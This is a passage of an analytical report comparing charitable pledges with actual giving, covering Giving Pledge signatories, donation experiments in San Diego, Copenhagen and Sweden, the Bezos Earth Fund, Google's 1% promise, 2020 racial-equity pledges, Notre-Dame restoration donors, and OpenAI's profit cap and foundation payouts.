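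Comparing the same person before and after signing doesn't solve the problem. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, and his wife Betty gave their foundation about $5 billion in stock in the early 2000s. They signed in 2012 and gave the foundation nothing between 2010 and 2017, so a simple comparison would suggest that signing made them less generous. Elon Musk made his first significant gift to his foundation, $255 million, four years after he signed. He was also much richer by then, so the pledge may not explain the gift.

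Soros's case shows that a very rich person can give away most of a fortune without signing, but it doesn't show that the pledge is useless. Jeff Bezos also declined to sign, and in 2019 the *Chronicle* credited him with a recent $2 billion promise, a small part of what was then the world's largest fortune. A fair comparison group of non-signers would include people like both of them.

### Signatories and other rich donors

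Giving by signatories and by their peers is hard to compare directly because the figures cover different periods. American billionaires donated or pledged about $185 billion over the decade to 2025, or 3.25% of their wealth, according to Fortune. The original signatories who are still billionaires have given away 16 to 18% of theirs over their whole lifetimes.

Yearly rates are easier to compare. The *Chronicle* cited a 2018 report by the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits and donors. The report found that about 2,000 American families with at least $500 million gave away about 1.2% of their assets in 2017. The 32 original signatories who were still billionaires in 2025 gave roughly 2.3% of their wealth a year, almost twice that rate.

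Most of that gap comes from Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates. The pledge can't explain their generosity, because they were already giving on a large scale when they created it. The other pledgers were worth about $137 billion in 2010 and $610 billion in 2025, and had given about $63 billion. That is about 1.3% a year by the same formula that produced the 2.3%, hardly more than Bridgespan's families gave.

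This is only a rough check. The gap looks smaller than it is because some of Bridgespan's families were themselves signatories, and larger because the signatories' total includes gifts from before 2010. There is no sign in the numbers that signing greatly increased giving by people other than the founders, but a modest effect is possible. Even an extra 0.1% a year from people with $610 billion would be $610 million.

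### Who signs, and why

Signatories differ from other billionaires in at least one way that could distort a comparison of their giving. *The Charity of the Extremely Wealthy* (Coupé and Monteiro, 2013) found that self-made billionaires were more likely to sign the Giving Pledge than those who inherited their wealth. Self-made billionaires were also more likely to appear on lists of the largest American donors, and they gave more when they did give. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for many other characteristics.

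Their explanation is mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on where it came from. In an article for FREE Policy Briefs, Coupé described heirs as "much less charitable" and warned that new fortunes would be harder to turn into charity once children inherited them. The finding doesn't show the effect of signing the Giving Pledge, but it does mean that a study of that effect has to compare self-made signatories with self-made non-signatories. Otherwise, researchers could attribute to the pledge generosity that is associated with having built a business.

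Sadeh, Tonin and Vlassopoulos also found in *Why give away your wealth?* that self-made billionaires were more likely to sign. At the time, 127 of the world's 1,645 known billionaires had signed, or about 8%, according to Brookings' *Technological innovators are changing philanthropy*. The three economists also sorted the motives in signatories' public letters into ten categories. The letters were mostly about what the signatories wanted to change in the world, often in businesslike language, though some signatories acknowledged that their wealth was partly due to luck.

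The letters are good evidence of how signatories want to explain their giving, but weaker evidence of why they give, since the writers knew the public would read them. They also can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's plans, because someone who had decided to give years earlier could write the same letter as someone Gates had just persuaded.

The pledge could also have effects that a comparison of signatories and non-signatories would miss. Katherine Lorenz, a granddaughter of the signatory George Mitchell, helped organize a group for the next generation of donors and told the *Chronicle* that its learning sessions had been wonderful. French Gates said that the pledge had started discussions about philanthropy in India and China. If the pledge also encouraged billionaires who never signed to give more, comparing them with signatories would understate its effect. Gates said early on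 that nobody would ever be able to measure how much more people gave because of the pledge group.

### Experiments with small promises

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide at random who gets the chance to make a promise. In *The Pledging Puzzle*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) asked 512 people at a university laboratory in San Diego to give $5 to GiveDirectly. The participants came to two sessions a week apart. One group could give immediately or refuse, another could promise to give the following week or refuse, and a third had all three options. People who promised knew that the researchers would ask them again a week later and that they could still refuse.

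In the group that could only give immediately, 31% gave, while 66% of the group that could only promise to give made a promise. Among those in the promise group who heard nothing more until the second session, 15 of the 32 who had promised broke their promise. Counting those who never promised, 35% gave in the end.

In the group with all three options, 21% gave immediately and 48% promised to give. Of those who promised and heard nothing more, 17 of 24 broke their promise, probably because the most generous people had already given. The share who eventually gave was again 35%. In both groups, the increase from 31% was too small to distinguish from chance.

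A thank-you email made more difference. The researchers sent one to randomly selected people on the day they promised to give. In the group with all three options, the email reduced the share who broke their promise from 71% to 48%, and the share who eventually gave was about 15 percentage points higher than in the group that could only give immediately. Recipients also reported feeling more pressure to donate. In the group that could only promise, the email had little effect.

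Andreoni and Serra-Garcia explain insincere promises with a simple model. Saying no to a fundraiser has an emotional cost, *s*. Breaking a promise later has a cost *r*, which is at least as high, but people care less about costs in the future, so they multiply it by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Someone who doesn't want to give will still promise if:

δr < s

Promising is then an easy way to put off saying no. In this model, a thank-you email works by raising *r*. A fuller version adds the pleasure of looking generous, which people get as soon as they promise.

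### Promises at the front door

People were even less reliable outside the laboratory. In *Promises Undone*, Fosgaard and Soetevent (2018) worked with volunteers who collected for the Danish Refugee Council in Copenhagen in November 2016. Of the 2,409 households that agreed to give, most gave cash, but 327 said they would pay later by mobile phone.

Some volunteers accepted this. Others asked how much the person would give, and a third group also wrote the amount on a flyer and signed it. Of the people who promised, 23% paid when no amount was stated, 29% when it was spoken and 36% when it was written. The difference between 23% and 36% was suggestive; a gap that large would arise about 8% of the time if the method made no difference. The average payment per promise, counting unpaid promises, rose from 16 kroner to 23 (roughly €2 to €3), but this increase could easily have been due to chance.

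The researchers couldn't match every payment to a household, but between 94 and 116 of the 327 people paid, so about two-thirds broke their promise. The University of Copenhagen (2022) gave the share as "at least 60 percent" when it announced the published version of the study.

More than 40% of the people whom volunteers asked to promise a specific amount refused to name one. Those who did promised an average of 85 kroner when they only had to say the amount, but 57 kroner when the volunteer wrote it down. The written promises were closer to what people paid. A charity that judged the two versions by the amounts promised would have preferred the spoken one, even though it brought in no more money.

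People who hadn't paid by the evening of the collection almost never did. Of the 361 phone donations, only five arrived after that day, all within three days. Giving people a one-week deadline made no noticeable difference.

The experiment had no group that had to pay on the spot, so it can't show whether the option to promise raised or lowered total giving. Without that option, some of the people who broke their promises would have said no, while others might have found some cash to give.

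### Promises that pay themselves

Promises worked much better in a Swedish experiment where the charity collected the promised money automatically unless the donor cancelled. Breman (2006), in *Give More Tomorrow*, studied 1,134 people who already gave monthly to Diakonia, a development charity that had their bank details. Callers asked a random half of them to increase their donations from the next payment, and the rest to do so two months after that.

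Donors who could wait agreed to increase their giving by an average of 24.6 kronor (about $3.30) a month, counting those who declined any increase. The average for donors who had to start immediately was 18.6 kronor, so the delay raised it by 32%. Most of the difference came from larger increases, since a similar share of each group agreed to give more (34% and 31%). The charity lost two months of extra income from the donors who waited, but their larger increases made up for it in about six months.

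A year later, the share of participants giving more than before the call had fallen from 34% to 31% in the group that could wait, and from 31% to 27% in the other group. About nine-tenths of the increases had therefore lasted, slightly more in the first group. Overall, 96.6% of participants were still giving every month, but that figure includes everyone who had refused to give more, so it doesn't measure how many kept their promises. *Give more tomorrow* (Breman 2011) reported a second experiment with consistent results.

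| Experiment | Promises kept | Effect on giving |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, promise or refuse | 53% | 35% gave, against 31% without promises; could be chance |
| San Diego, with the option to give immediately | 29% | 35% gave, against 31%; could be chance |
| The same, with a thank-you email | 52% | About 15 points more people gave |
| Copenhagen, no stated amount | 23% | No group without promises |
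| Copenhagen, written amount | 36% | Larger average payment than with no stated amount; could be chance |
| Sweden, automatic payment after a delay | About 90% after a year | Increases 32% larger than with immediate payment |

The Swedish result partly reflects who took part. In a separate paper, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) pointed out that Breman studied people who already gave, while their own participants were not yet donors. But automatic payment probably mattered more, because it kept Swedish donors giving even if they forgot, whereas donors in Copenhagen who forgot gave nothing.

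### Giving What We Can and Founders Pledge

Two other pledges fall between these small promises and the Giving Pledge. Members of Giving What We Can, an effective altruism organization, promise at least 10% of their income to charity. The promise isn't legally binding, but members are asked to record their donations. Because it applies to each year's income, a member can fall behind within a year, whereas a Giving Pledge signatory can't fall behind before death.

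Records like these don't show whether members who stop reporting have also stopped giving, since some may just dislike paperwork. If 60 of 100 members report giving 10% and the other 40 file no report, between 60% and 100% kept the promise. A drop-out rate based on reports is therefore an upper limit on the share who quit giving.

Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to make a legally binding commitment to donate a share of what they personally receive when they sell their company. Because many start-ups fail and others take years to find a buyer, the total pledged will always be much larger than the total paid, even if every founder keeps the promise. The right test is to compare payments only with the commitments of founders who have sold.

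High compliance with either pledge would be good evidence that people can keep such promises, especially when they know exactly how much they owe and when. But it wouldn't show that the pledge caused the giving, because people who join Giving What We Can, like many of the first Giving Pledge signatories, were already unusually interested in charity.

### From five dollars to billions

The percentages from the experiments probably don't apply to billionaires. Many people in Copenhagen may have forgotten to pay a few euros, but billionaires have lawyers and staff to remind them. Signing the Giving Pledge also takes more thought than promising a small donation at the door. Charities also seem to collect large pledges more reliably than the Danish volunteers collected theirs. A charity executive told Fortune (2026) that donors come through "most of the time". That is one person's impression,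 and it probably concerns pledges to a particular charity, whose staff can call the donor when the money is late.

The reasons people break promises carry over better. Signatories get the publicity when they sign, but often don't have to keep or break the pledge until decades later. In Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's model, this delay makes insincere promises more attractive. If people discount the future by 5% a year, an unpleasant consequence 30 years away counts for less than a quarter as much as the same one today. Someone might then sign to avoid the awkwardness of refusing Gates or Buffett, even if breaking the pledge would eventually be four times as unpleasant.

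Publicity, however, gives billionaires a reason to honor their pledges that the people in San Diego didn't have. Nobody knew the names of those who kept their $5, whereas newspapers write about billionaires who leave the Giving Pledge. But signatories can also abandon the pledge quietly, as Peter Thiel pointed out. The people in San Diego had to come back a week later and say yes or no, while the Giving Pledge never asks signatories for a final answer.

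Signing has therefore probably led some billionaires to give more, but its average effect on people who weren't already large donors has probably been small. The rough comparison with Bridgespan's families also suggests this. The experiments suggest that pledges could have a larger effect if someone who expects the money contacts the donor, or if payments continue unless the donor stops them. The Giving Pledge holds gatherings that may put some pressure on members to give, but it has nothing like Diakonia's monthly debit.

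## Pledges with a stated sum or deadline

The Giving Pledge has no fixed sum and no deadline before death. Other donors have promised a specific sum, a deadline, or both. If the risk of embarrassment makes people keep their word, these promises should be kept more often, because anyone can see when the money is late. Four prominent examples have had very different results: Jeff Bezos's climate fund, Google's promise to give away 1% of its equity and profits, the racial-equity commitments that American companies made in 2020, and the pledges to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris.

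### The Bezos Earth Fund

In February 2020 Bezos promised $10 billion to fight climate change. He created the Bezos Earth Fund to distribute the money, and the fund has committed to disbursing all of it by 2030. The fund publishes data on its grants. *What's inside the $10B Bezos Earth Fund* (Si, 2024) reports that it had paid out $1.7 billion by May 2024, and *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026) puts the total at about $2.4 billion by the fall of 2026. By then the fund had disbursed 24% of the money, and almost two-thirds of the time had passed.

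*Jeff Bezos’ $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* (Elgin and Alexander, 2026) reported in June that the fund's spending had fallen to $183 million in 2025 and was on course for at least $400 million in 2026. It also reported that the fund had allocated 28% of the $10 billion, or $2.8 billion. Two months earlier, *Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion for climate change* (Lake, 2026) had put the amount deployed at $2.3 billion. The higher figure probably includes grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid.

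Elgin and Alexander also wrote that the fund was spending at about half the pace it needed. That is correct for its average since 2020, but to distribute the remaining $7.6 billion in the four years after 2026, it would have to spend $1.9 billion a year, nearly five times as much as in 2026. If it continued at $400 million a year, it would finish around 2045.

Bezos can easily afford the remaining $7.6 billion. He gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026, to all causes, which was less than 0.3% of his stake. He still has more than 878 million shares, worth about $227 billion at the same prices, and $7.6 billion is a little over 3% of that. John could identify the recipients of only 22.5% of the shares Bezos donated in 2026, including about $25 million for the Earth Fund's foundation. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the $7.6 billion he has already transferred and how much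 he could still keep.

The fund's officials say they still plan to spend everything by the end of the decade, and that they take time to study a field before entering it. They have some reason to be careful. Early on, the fund committed more than $37 million to help electrify every American school bus by 2030, expecting the federal government to provide most of the money. The government later delayed or halted its support, and just over 1% of school buses are now electric. But large climate donors can move faster. MacKenzie Scott gave environmental groups more than $1 billion in 2025, over five times what the Earth Fund spent that year.

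So far, the only visible penalty for falling behind has been critical news coverage. The fund could still meet its deadline by making a few very large grants, although Elgin and Alexander found no new strategy for speeding up its giving.

Elon Musk's latest promise has an earlier deadline. In October 2026 he said he would give one of his SpaceX shares to every child in America. Under the current plan, SpaceX will issue a share in December to each active Trump Account, a type of investment account for children, and Musk will match it in June 2027. The two sets of shares are worth nearly $18 billion in total, but Musk had not transferred any of his by December 1. The number of shares and the date are public, so anyone can easily check whether he keeps this promise.

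### Google's 1%

In the *Founders' IPO Letter*, part of Google's 2004 filing to sell shares to the public, Larry Page and Sergey Brin said they intended to give the new Google Foundation employee time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". This is the closest precedent for an AI developer that promises to share its wealth when it goes public.

The letter set no deadline, and "in some form" left Google free to decide later what would count. A spokesman told Search Engine Watch for *No More Google Foundation Funding For "Foreseeable Future," Says Google* (2006) that Google had used its first annual report after the listing to extend the commitment beyond the foundation to other work under the name Google.org.

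In October 2005, Google (2005) published more exact terms. It would "donate and invest" the value of 3 million shares, 1% of the total after the listing, over up to 20 years. It would do the same with 1% of each year's profits. Google set no fixed schedule and could also put the money into for-profit businesses, according to a *Mercury News* article republished by NextBillion (2005), so some of the money might be invested rather than given away.

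The foundation received $90 million in cash at the end of 2005. Google said it did not expect to give the foundation more "for the foreseeable future". Google counted the cash as about 300,000 of the 3 million shares, according to techpartner.news' *Google funds social entreprenuer program*. The foundation, the recipient named in the founders' letter, therefore got about a tenth of the equity part. Google also committed up to $175 million over three years to the rest of Google.org.

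By paying in cash instead of shares, Google greatly reduced what the foundation could gain. *The archeology of Google Inc. from foundation to IPO* (Dudouet and Vion, 2025) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a market value of $2.47 trillion by January 2025. If 3 million of the original shares still made up about 1% of the company, they were worth roughly $25 billion. The foundation's tenth would have been worth about $2.5 billion if Google had donated shares and the foundation had kept them all. But the foundation could spend the cash immediately.

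The profit part also started small and became very large:

| Year | Company profit | 1% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $0.4 billion | $4 million |
| 2010 | $8.5 billion | $85 million |
| 2024 | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Google said it gave $184 million in 2010, including gifts in kind, according to *Google finds it hard to reinvent* (2011), a summary of a *New York Times* article. That may have been enough to keep the promise on schedule. Spreading the remaining 2.7 million shares evenly over 20 years would mean giving 135,000 a year, worth about $60 million to $85 million at 2010 prices. Adding 1% of profits brings the total to between $145 million and $170 million. But Google was already giving free advertising to nonprofits before the founders made their promise, and if such advertising made up much of the $184 million, the cash fell short.

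Nonprofit Quarterly (2010) said that the $100 million Google gave in 2009 fulfilled its founders' promise. The yearly total alone can't establish that, because it doesn't show how much came from profits and how much from shares, or how much was donated rather than invested.

The purpose of the money also changed. When Larry Brilliant stepped down as head of Google.org in 2009, he said Google stood behind the 1% commitment. He also signaled that Google.org might cut funding for nonprofits whose work didn't closely align with Google's projects, according to Helft's *Google Chief for Charity Steps Down on Revamp*. Google could make this change without asking anyone because it had kept most of the money outside the foundation.

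The 20-year period for the equity pledge ended in 2025. There seems to be no public account of what happened to all 3 million shares, so outsiders can't tell whether Google kept that pledge. The company got some bad press around 2011 for accomplishing less than it had advertised, but nobody could make it give the money.

### The racial-equity pledges of 2020

After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, many large American companies promised money to reduce racial inequality. The Washington Post's *Corporate America's $50 billion promise to confront racial justice* (2021) put the total for the 50 largest public companies at $49.5 billion. McKinsey's *It's a start* (2020) counted $66 billion in pledges from the 1,000 largest companies by the end of October 2020.

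These totals are a poor measure of how much the companies planned to give away. The *Post* counted $45.2 billion in loans and investments that the companies could profit from, more than half of it in mortgages. Two banks, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, accounted for nearly all of it. Grants came to $4.2 billion, or about 8% of the total, and some companies planned to spread theirs over ten years. Together, the grants equaled 0.8% of the $525.6 billion in profits that the 50 companies had earned in their most recent year.

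JPMorgan's commitment shows how counting loans made the numbers so large. The bank pledged $28 billion in housing and business loans and a little over $1 billion for philanthropy. Borrowers have to repay the loans with interest, so the bank gives up far less than it lends. It might also have made some of the loans anyway. William Spriggs, an economist at Howard University, said of the banks' commitments, "These are loans they were supposed to make if they didn't discriminate."

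The loans could still help many people. The $12 billion JPMorgan pledged for home loans over five years would raise its yearly home lending to Black and Latino borrowers by 28% from its 2019 level. But the bank declined to tell the *Post* how many Black families had received mortgages so far.

Other companies put money into financial institutions that serve Black communities, often as deposits they could withdraw. Netflix placed $10 million with Hope Credit Union in Mississippi, in a certificate of deposit that renewed every three months. Netflix said it had no plans to withdraw, although having that option was important. The head of a bank that received such deposits worried about making ten-year loans with money that companies might want back in three years.

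By August 2021, 37 companies had confirmed paying out at least $1.7 billion, or about 3% of the $49.5 billion. Seven companies that gave the *Post* other data refused to say how much they had spent. Two months earlier, *Corporate America* (Johnson 2021), a commentary in *Fortune*, had put spending at $250 million. Total spending is unlikely to have risen almost sevenfold in two months, so the two counts probably used different definitions or sources.

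No organization was responsible for tracking the pledges, and companies did not have to report on them. Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on grants, concluded in *Are corporations making good on their racial equity pledges?* that it was impossible to know. JUST Capital, which rates companies on social issues, later began tracking the 100 largest employers but relied on what they chose to disclose. Nobody seems to have audited the combined total since. A company could therefore quietly pay less than it had promised with little risk of anyone finding out.

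An older pledge by Wells Fargo was easier to check. In 2017 the bank promised $60 billion in lending to create at least 250,000 Black homeowners within ten years. By 2021 it reported $18.6 billion in mortgages to 72,758 Black borrowers. It was behind schedule, with 29% of its homeowner target met after about 40% of the time. The figures are the bank's own and count loans rather than gifts.

### The Notre-Dame donors

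Fire destroyed the roof and spire of Notre-Dame on April 15, 2019. Within days, four groups of donors had together pledged €600 million. Bernard Arnault's family and his luxury company LVMH promised €200 million. The Bettencourt family promised the same amount through their foundation, their holding company and L'Oréal. Kering's founder, François Pinault, and the oil company Total promised €100 million each.

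Two months later, none of the four had paid anything. Small donors, many of them American, were covering the first bills and the wages of up to 150 workers, the Associated Press reported in *Small donors, not French tycoons, help pay Notre Dame works*. The large donors said they were waiting for contracts and plans. A spokesman for Pinault said his side was willing to pay once there was "a contractual framework", and LVMH said it would pay as the work progressed, Mediapart reported. Both Arnault and Pinault finalized their pledges that September, according to The Art Newspaper (2019), so their reasons for waiting were probably not just excuses.

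By then a new law had named the organizations that could collect donations and created a public body to manage the restoration. The Cour des comptes, France's state audit office, tracked the donations from the beginning. In its first report, *La conservation et la restauration de la cathédrale Notre-Dame-de-Paris* (2020), it found that donors had paid €184 million by the end of 2019 and promised another €640 million. It warned that the economic crisis caused by Covid-19 might endanger some of the promises.

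The audit *Le chantier de la cathédrale Notre-Dame de Paris* (2022) found that 98% of the money promised for the cathedral was under contract by October 2021. Some donors paid all at once, while others paid in installments, either on fixed dates or when the collectors asked. The cathedral reopened in December 2024, as planned. Securing the building cost €151 million, and the restoration stayed within its budget of €552 million.

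A month before the reopening, Philippe Jost, the head of the restoration, said that the billionaires had "fully fulfilled their financial commitments", according to Adamson (2024), in *Notre Dame's restoration surplus of nearly $150M*. The auditors' third report, *Le chantier de la cathédrale de Notre-Dame* (2025), suggests that this was true of the payments they owed by then, but that they had not yet paid everything they had promised:

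| € million | Gifts and pledges recorded by September 2022 | Received by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fondation Notre Dame | 358 | 283 |
| Fondation du patrimoine | 232 | 201 |
| Fondation de France | 31 | 31 |
| Public body in charge of the restoration | 208 | 171 |
| Total | 829 | 686 |

These four collectors had received 83% of the money. The Bettencourt family and L'Oréal had pledged their €200 million directly to the public body. It had received only €171 million from all its donors, so at least €29 million of their pledge was unpaid.

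The €143 million gap nearly equals the surplus of about €140 million that Jost announced, so most of the surplus was probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid, because the collectors had not yet needed it. The public body plans to spend the surplus on damage that predates the fire, and had already committed €67 million of it. Because the original appeal was for fire damage, the collectors had to ask the large donors for permission, and the auditors report that the donors have agreed. The donors will probably make their final payments as that work proceeds, but not all of the payments had arrived by the end of 2024.

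The donors also claimed less tax relief than they could have. The Fondation Notre Dame issued tax receipts for only €32 million of roughly €350 million in donations, because many large donors did not ask for them. Pinault's holding company had announced soon after the fire that it would not seek a tax break.

### What the four promises had in common

| | Bezos Earth Fund | Google | Racial-equity pledges | Notre-Dame |
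|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $10 billion | 3 million shares, plus 1% of yearly profits | $49.5 billion, including $4.2 billion in grants | About €825 million, including €600 million from four donor groups |
| Deadline | 2030 | Up to 20 years for the shares | Varied, up to 10 years | None for the pledges, but reopening planned for 2024 |
| Named recipient | The donor's own fund | The company's own foundation, later Google.org | Varied by company | A public body and approved charities |
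| Independent tracking | Journalists, using the fund's data | None of the full promise | Journalists and nonprofits, using companies' data | State auditors |
| Known result | 24% paid after almost seven years | $90 million to the foundation, the rest unclear | At least 3% paid after 15 months | 83% received after less than six years |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the racial-equity count was made so early and included loans. But they show that a clear sum and deadline aren't enough to keep a pledge on schedule. Bezos set both, and his fund is further behind than the Notre-Dame donors were at any similar stage after 2021. Publishing the data exposes the delay but gives no one the power to end it.

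Notre-Dame differed mainly in having an independent recipient with signed contracts and regular bills to pay. When the recipient needed money, the collectors asked the donors for the next installment. The experiments with small promises also suggest that such requests help, and a signed contract is easier to enforce than a promise to the public.

However, Notre-Dame also had a popular cause, a clear end to the work, and national attention. Spending money on rebuilding one cathedral is also easier than finding good uses for $10 billion in climate grants. Four cases are too few to show how much each of these advantages mattered.

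## OpenAI's promises and payments

OpenAI's promise to share its profits was firmer than the Giving Pledge, because OpenAI wrote it into its contracts with investors. In 2025 it replaced those terms. The charity that would have received the extra profits now owns a large part of the company instead and has begun giving money away.

### The 2019 profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone. Building AGI would take billions of dollars, and a charity can't sell shares. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a company that the nonprofit would control, with a cap on what investors and employees could earn. All returns above the cap would belong to the nonprofit.

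The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. According to TechCrunch, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after making $1 billion. If the investment earned $3 billion in total, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI negotiated each later investor's cap separately and expected them to be lower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was by then a single-digit multiple, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

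OpenAI did not promise to keep the cap. It said it was legally and personally committed to its mission, but added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes." Google's founders had kept a similar freedom when they promised 1% of their company "in some form".

OpenAI seems to have loosened the cap well before removing it. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 1,500 times by 2040, and an investment growing by less than 20% a year would never reach the cap.

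### What the nonprofit got in exchange

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to entirely separate the nonprofit from the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed a revised restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission.

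The foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later, which pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The warrant pays more the further the price has risen.

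Under the old terms, the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity and the right to all profits above the caps, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the change. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps or the warrant, so any comparison needs an assumption. If the caps took effect once OpenAI had distributed $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would get about 2% of that first trillion and everything after it.

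If OpenAI eventually distributed $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.02 trillion under the old terms: $20 billion of the first trillion and all of the other four. Under the new terms it would get 26%, or $1.3 trillion, plus the value of the warrant. The table applies the same assumption to a smaller and a larger total.

| Total distributed | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Nonprofit's share under the new terms, without the warrant |
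|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion (2%) | $130 billion (26%) |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion (80%) | $1.3 trillion (26%) |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion (97%) | $8 trillion (26%) |

The journalist Garrison Lovely derived the largest total in his newsletter Obsolete from an economist's estimate of what AGI could be worth. He also cited a report that the warrant could bring the foundation "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI were worth $5 trillion. Even $900 billion from the warrant would raise the foundation's total to only $2.2 trillion, a little over half of what the old terms would have given it in this example.

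The new terms give the nonprofit more than the old ones would unless OpenAI distributes more than about $1.3 trillion. The foundation therefore gave up part of its share of extreme profits for a much larger share of ordinary ones. That may have been a sensible trade for a charity, but it reduced the nonprofit's share of extreme profits, which the 2019 promise was specifically about.

This result depends heavily on the caps. If the $1 trillion threshold had grown by 20% a year for 15 years, it would have reached $15.4 trillion. If OpenAI were then worth $5 trillion, the old terms would have given the nonprofit $100 billion, less than a tenth of what the new terms would give it. If OpenAI were worth $30.9 trillion, the old terms would have given the nonprofit $15.8 trillion, about twice the value of its 26% stake. OpenAI has also issued more shares since the restructuring, which has reportedly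 reduced the foundation's stake to about 22.5%.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, as Lovely recounts. That could be right if the caps were low and OpenAI goes on to earn many trillions of dollars, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the terms of the caps.

The attorneys general had access to more information. Delaware wanted the nonprofit treated fairly, among other aims, and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the state agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's statement that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Neither office included its calculations in these documents.

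### Why OpenAI removed the caps

In May 2025, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This was OpenAI's main public reason for dropping the structure. OpenAI also said that ordinary shares would help it raise money and keep talented staff. Lovely reported that, in a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI said many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. In the same letter, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was meeting all its legal obligations.

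Altman's argument is weaker than it looks because, if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, the caps would rarely take effect and investors would have little reason to want them removed. Lovely concluded instead that investors had begun to think OpenAI might reach the caps. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise funds.

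Zingales's point applies to the first investors but not necessarily to later ones. Microsoft invested $13 billion and projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times as much, according to trial evidence reported in The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* When the restructuring closed, Microsoft's new stake was already worth $135 billion. If its cap was a single-digit multiple of its investment, as Altman said of the cap in 2021, the old terms would have limited its return to less than $130 billion, a real cost to an investor in that position.

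Investors also had leverage over OpenAI. According to Lovely, OpenAI avoided having to return $26.6 billion to them because they accepted the new structure. SoftBank had approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment shortly before the restructuring closed. The need for money was therefore probably a real reason for the change. But this means OpenAI gave up its cap on investors' profits when the cap began to hinder fundraising, which is when such a promise starts to matter.

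### What the foundation has paid out

The foundation announced a $25 billion commitment on the day of the restructuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, said the money would go first to health research and to technical work to make society resilient to AI's risks. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) set no date for spending the money.

The best figures for the foundation's finances come from its tax filing for 2025, which *The New York Times* obtained and described in an article on December 1, 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts the article. At the end of 2025 the foundation had $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, for a total of $167 billion, more than any other American charity had.

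The $26.8 billion is probably the estimated value of the warrant. If so, the foundation can't expect those shares until about 2040, and it will get none if the share price has risen less than tenfold by then.

The filing also lists about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations in 2025. Nearly all of this came from a single $40.5 million round for 208 community nonprofits, described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The grants equaled 0.025% of the foundation's year-end assets. That percentage makes the foundation look worse than it should, because the foundation began 2025 with only $14 million and held its new stake for just two months.

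The OpenAI Foundation's giving in 2026 is a fairer test. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The article gives no source for these figures, and the tax filing can't confirm them because it covers only 2025. If approved grants count, the figures fit the foundation's earlier announcement that it would give at least $1 billion within a year. One part is well documented, as OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million to spend as they chose.

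If the foundation kept approving $1 billion every eight months, it would need almost 17 years to commit the full $25 billion, and longer to pay it. Its assets could also grow far faster than it gives, since $1 billion is 0.6% of the assets it held at the end of 2025.

No payout rule requires the OpenAI Foundation to give faster. Despite its name, it is not legally a private foundation, so the 5% minimum doesn't apply. The nonprofit filed its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on the form for charities other than private foundations, and the *Times* also reported that it is "not private". If the 5% rule did apply, the foundation would have to distribute roughly $7 billion to $8 billion a year, depending on whether the warrant counted. At that rate, it could distribute the full $25 billion in three to four years.

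A new charity needs time to hire staff and find good projects, so a slow first year is not strong evidence that the foundation will break its promise. The foundation also has less cash available than its assets suggest because, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy noted, much of its wealth exists on paper. MacKenzie Scott could give away $7 billion in 2025 because Amazon shares are easy to sell on the stock market. OpenAI is still private, so the foundation has to find buyers for its shares or wait for the company to go public.

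### What the foundation owns and what it can decide

The transfer of shares to the foundation is irrevocable, so OpenAI's executives and investors can't take them back for themselves, whereas a Giving Pledge signatory could take back a promised gift by rewriting a will. The shares are charitable assets, which California's attorney general has a duty to protect. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The public therefore has someone who can go to court on its behalf, which it lacks under the Giving Pledge.

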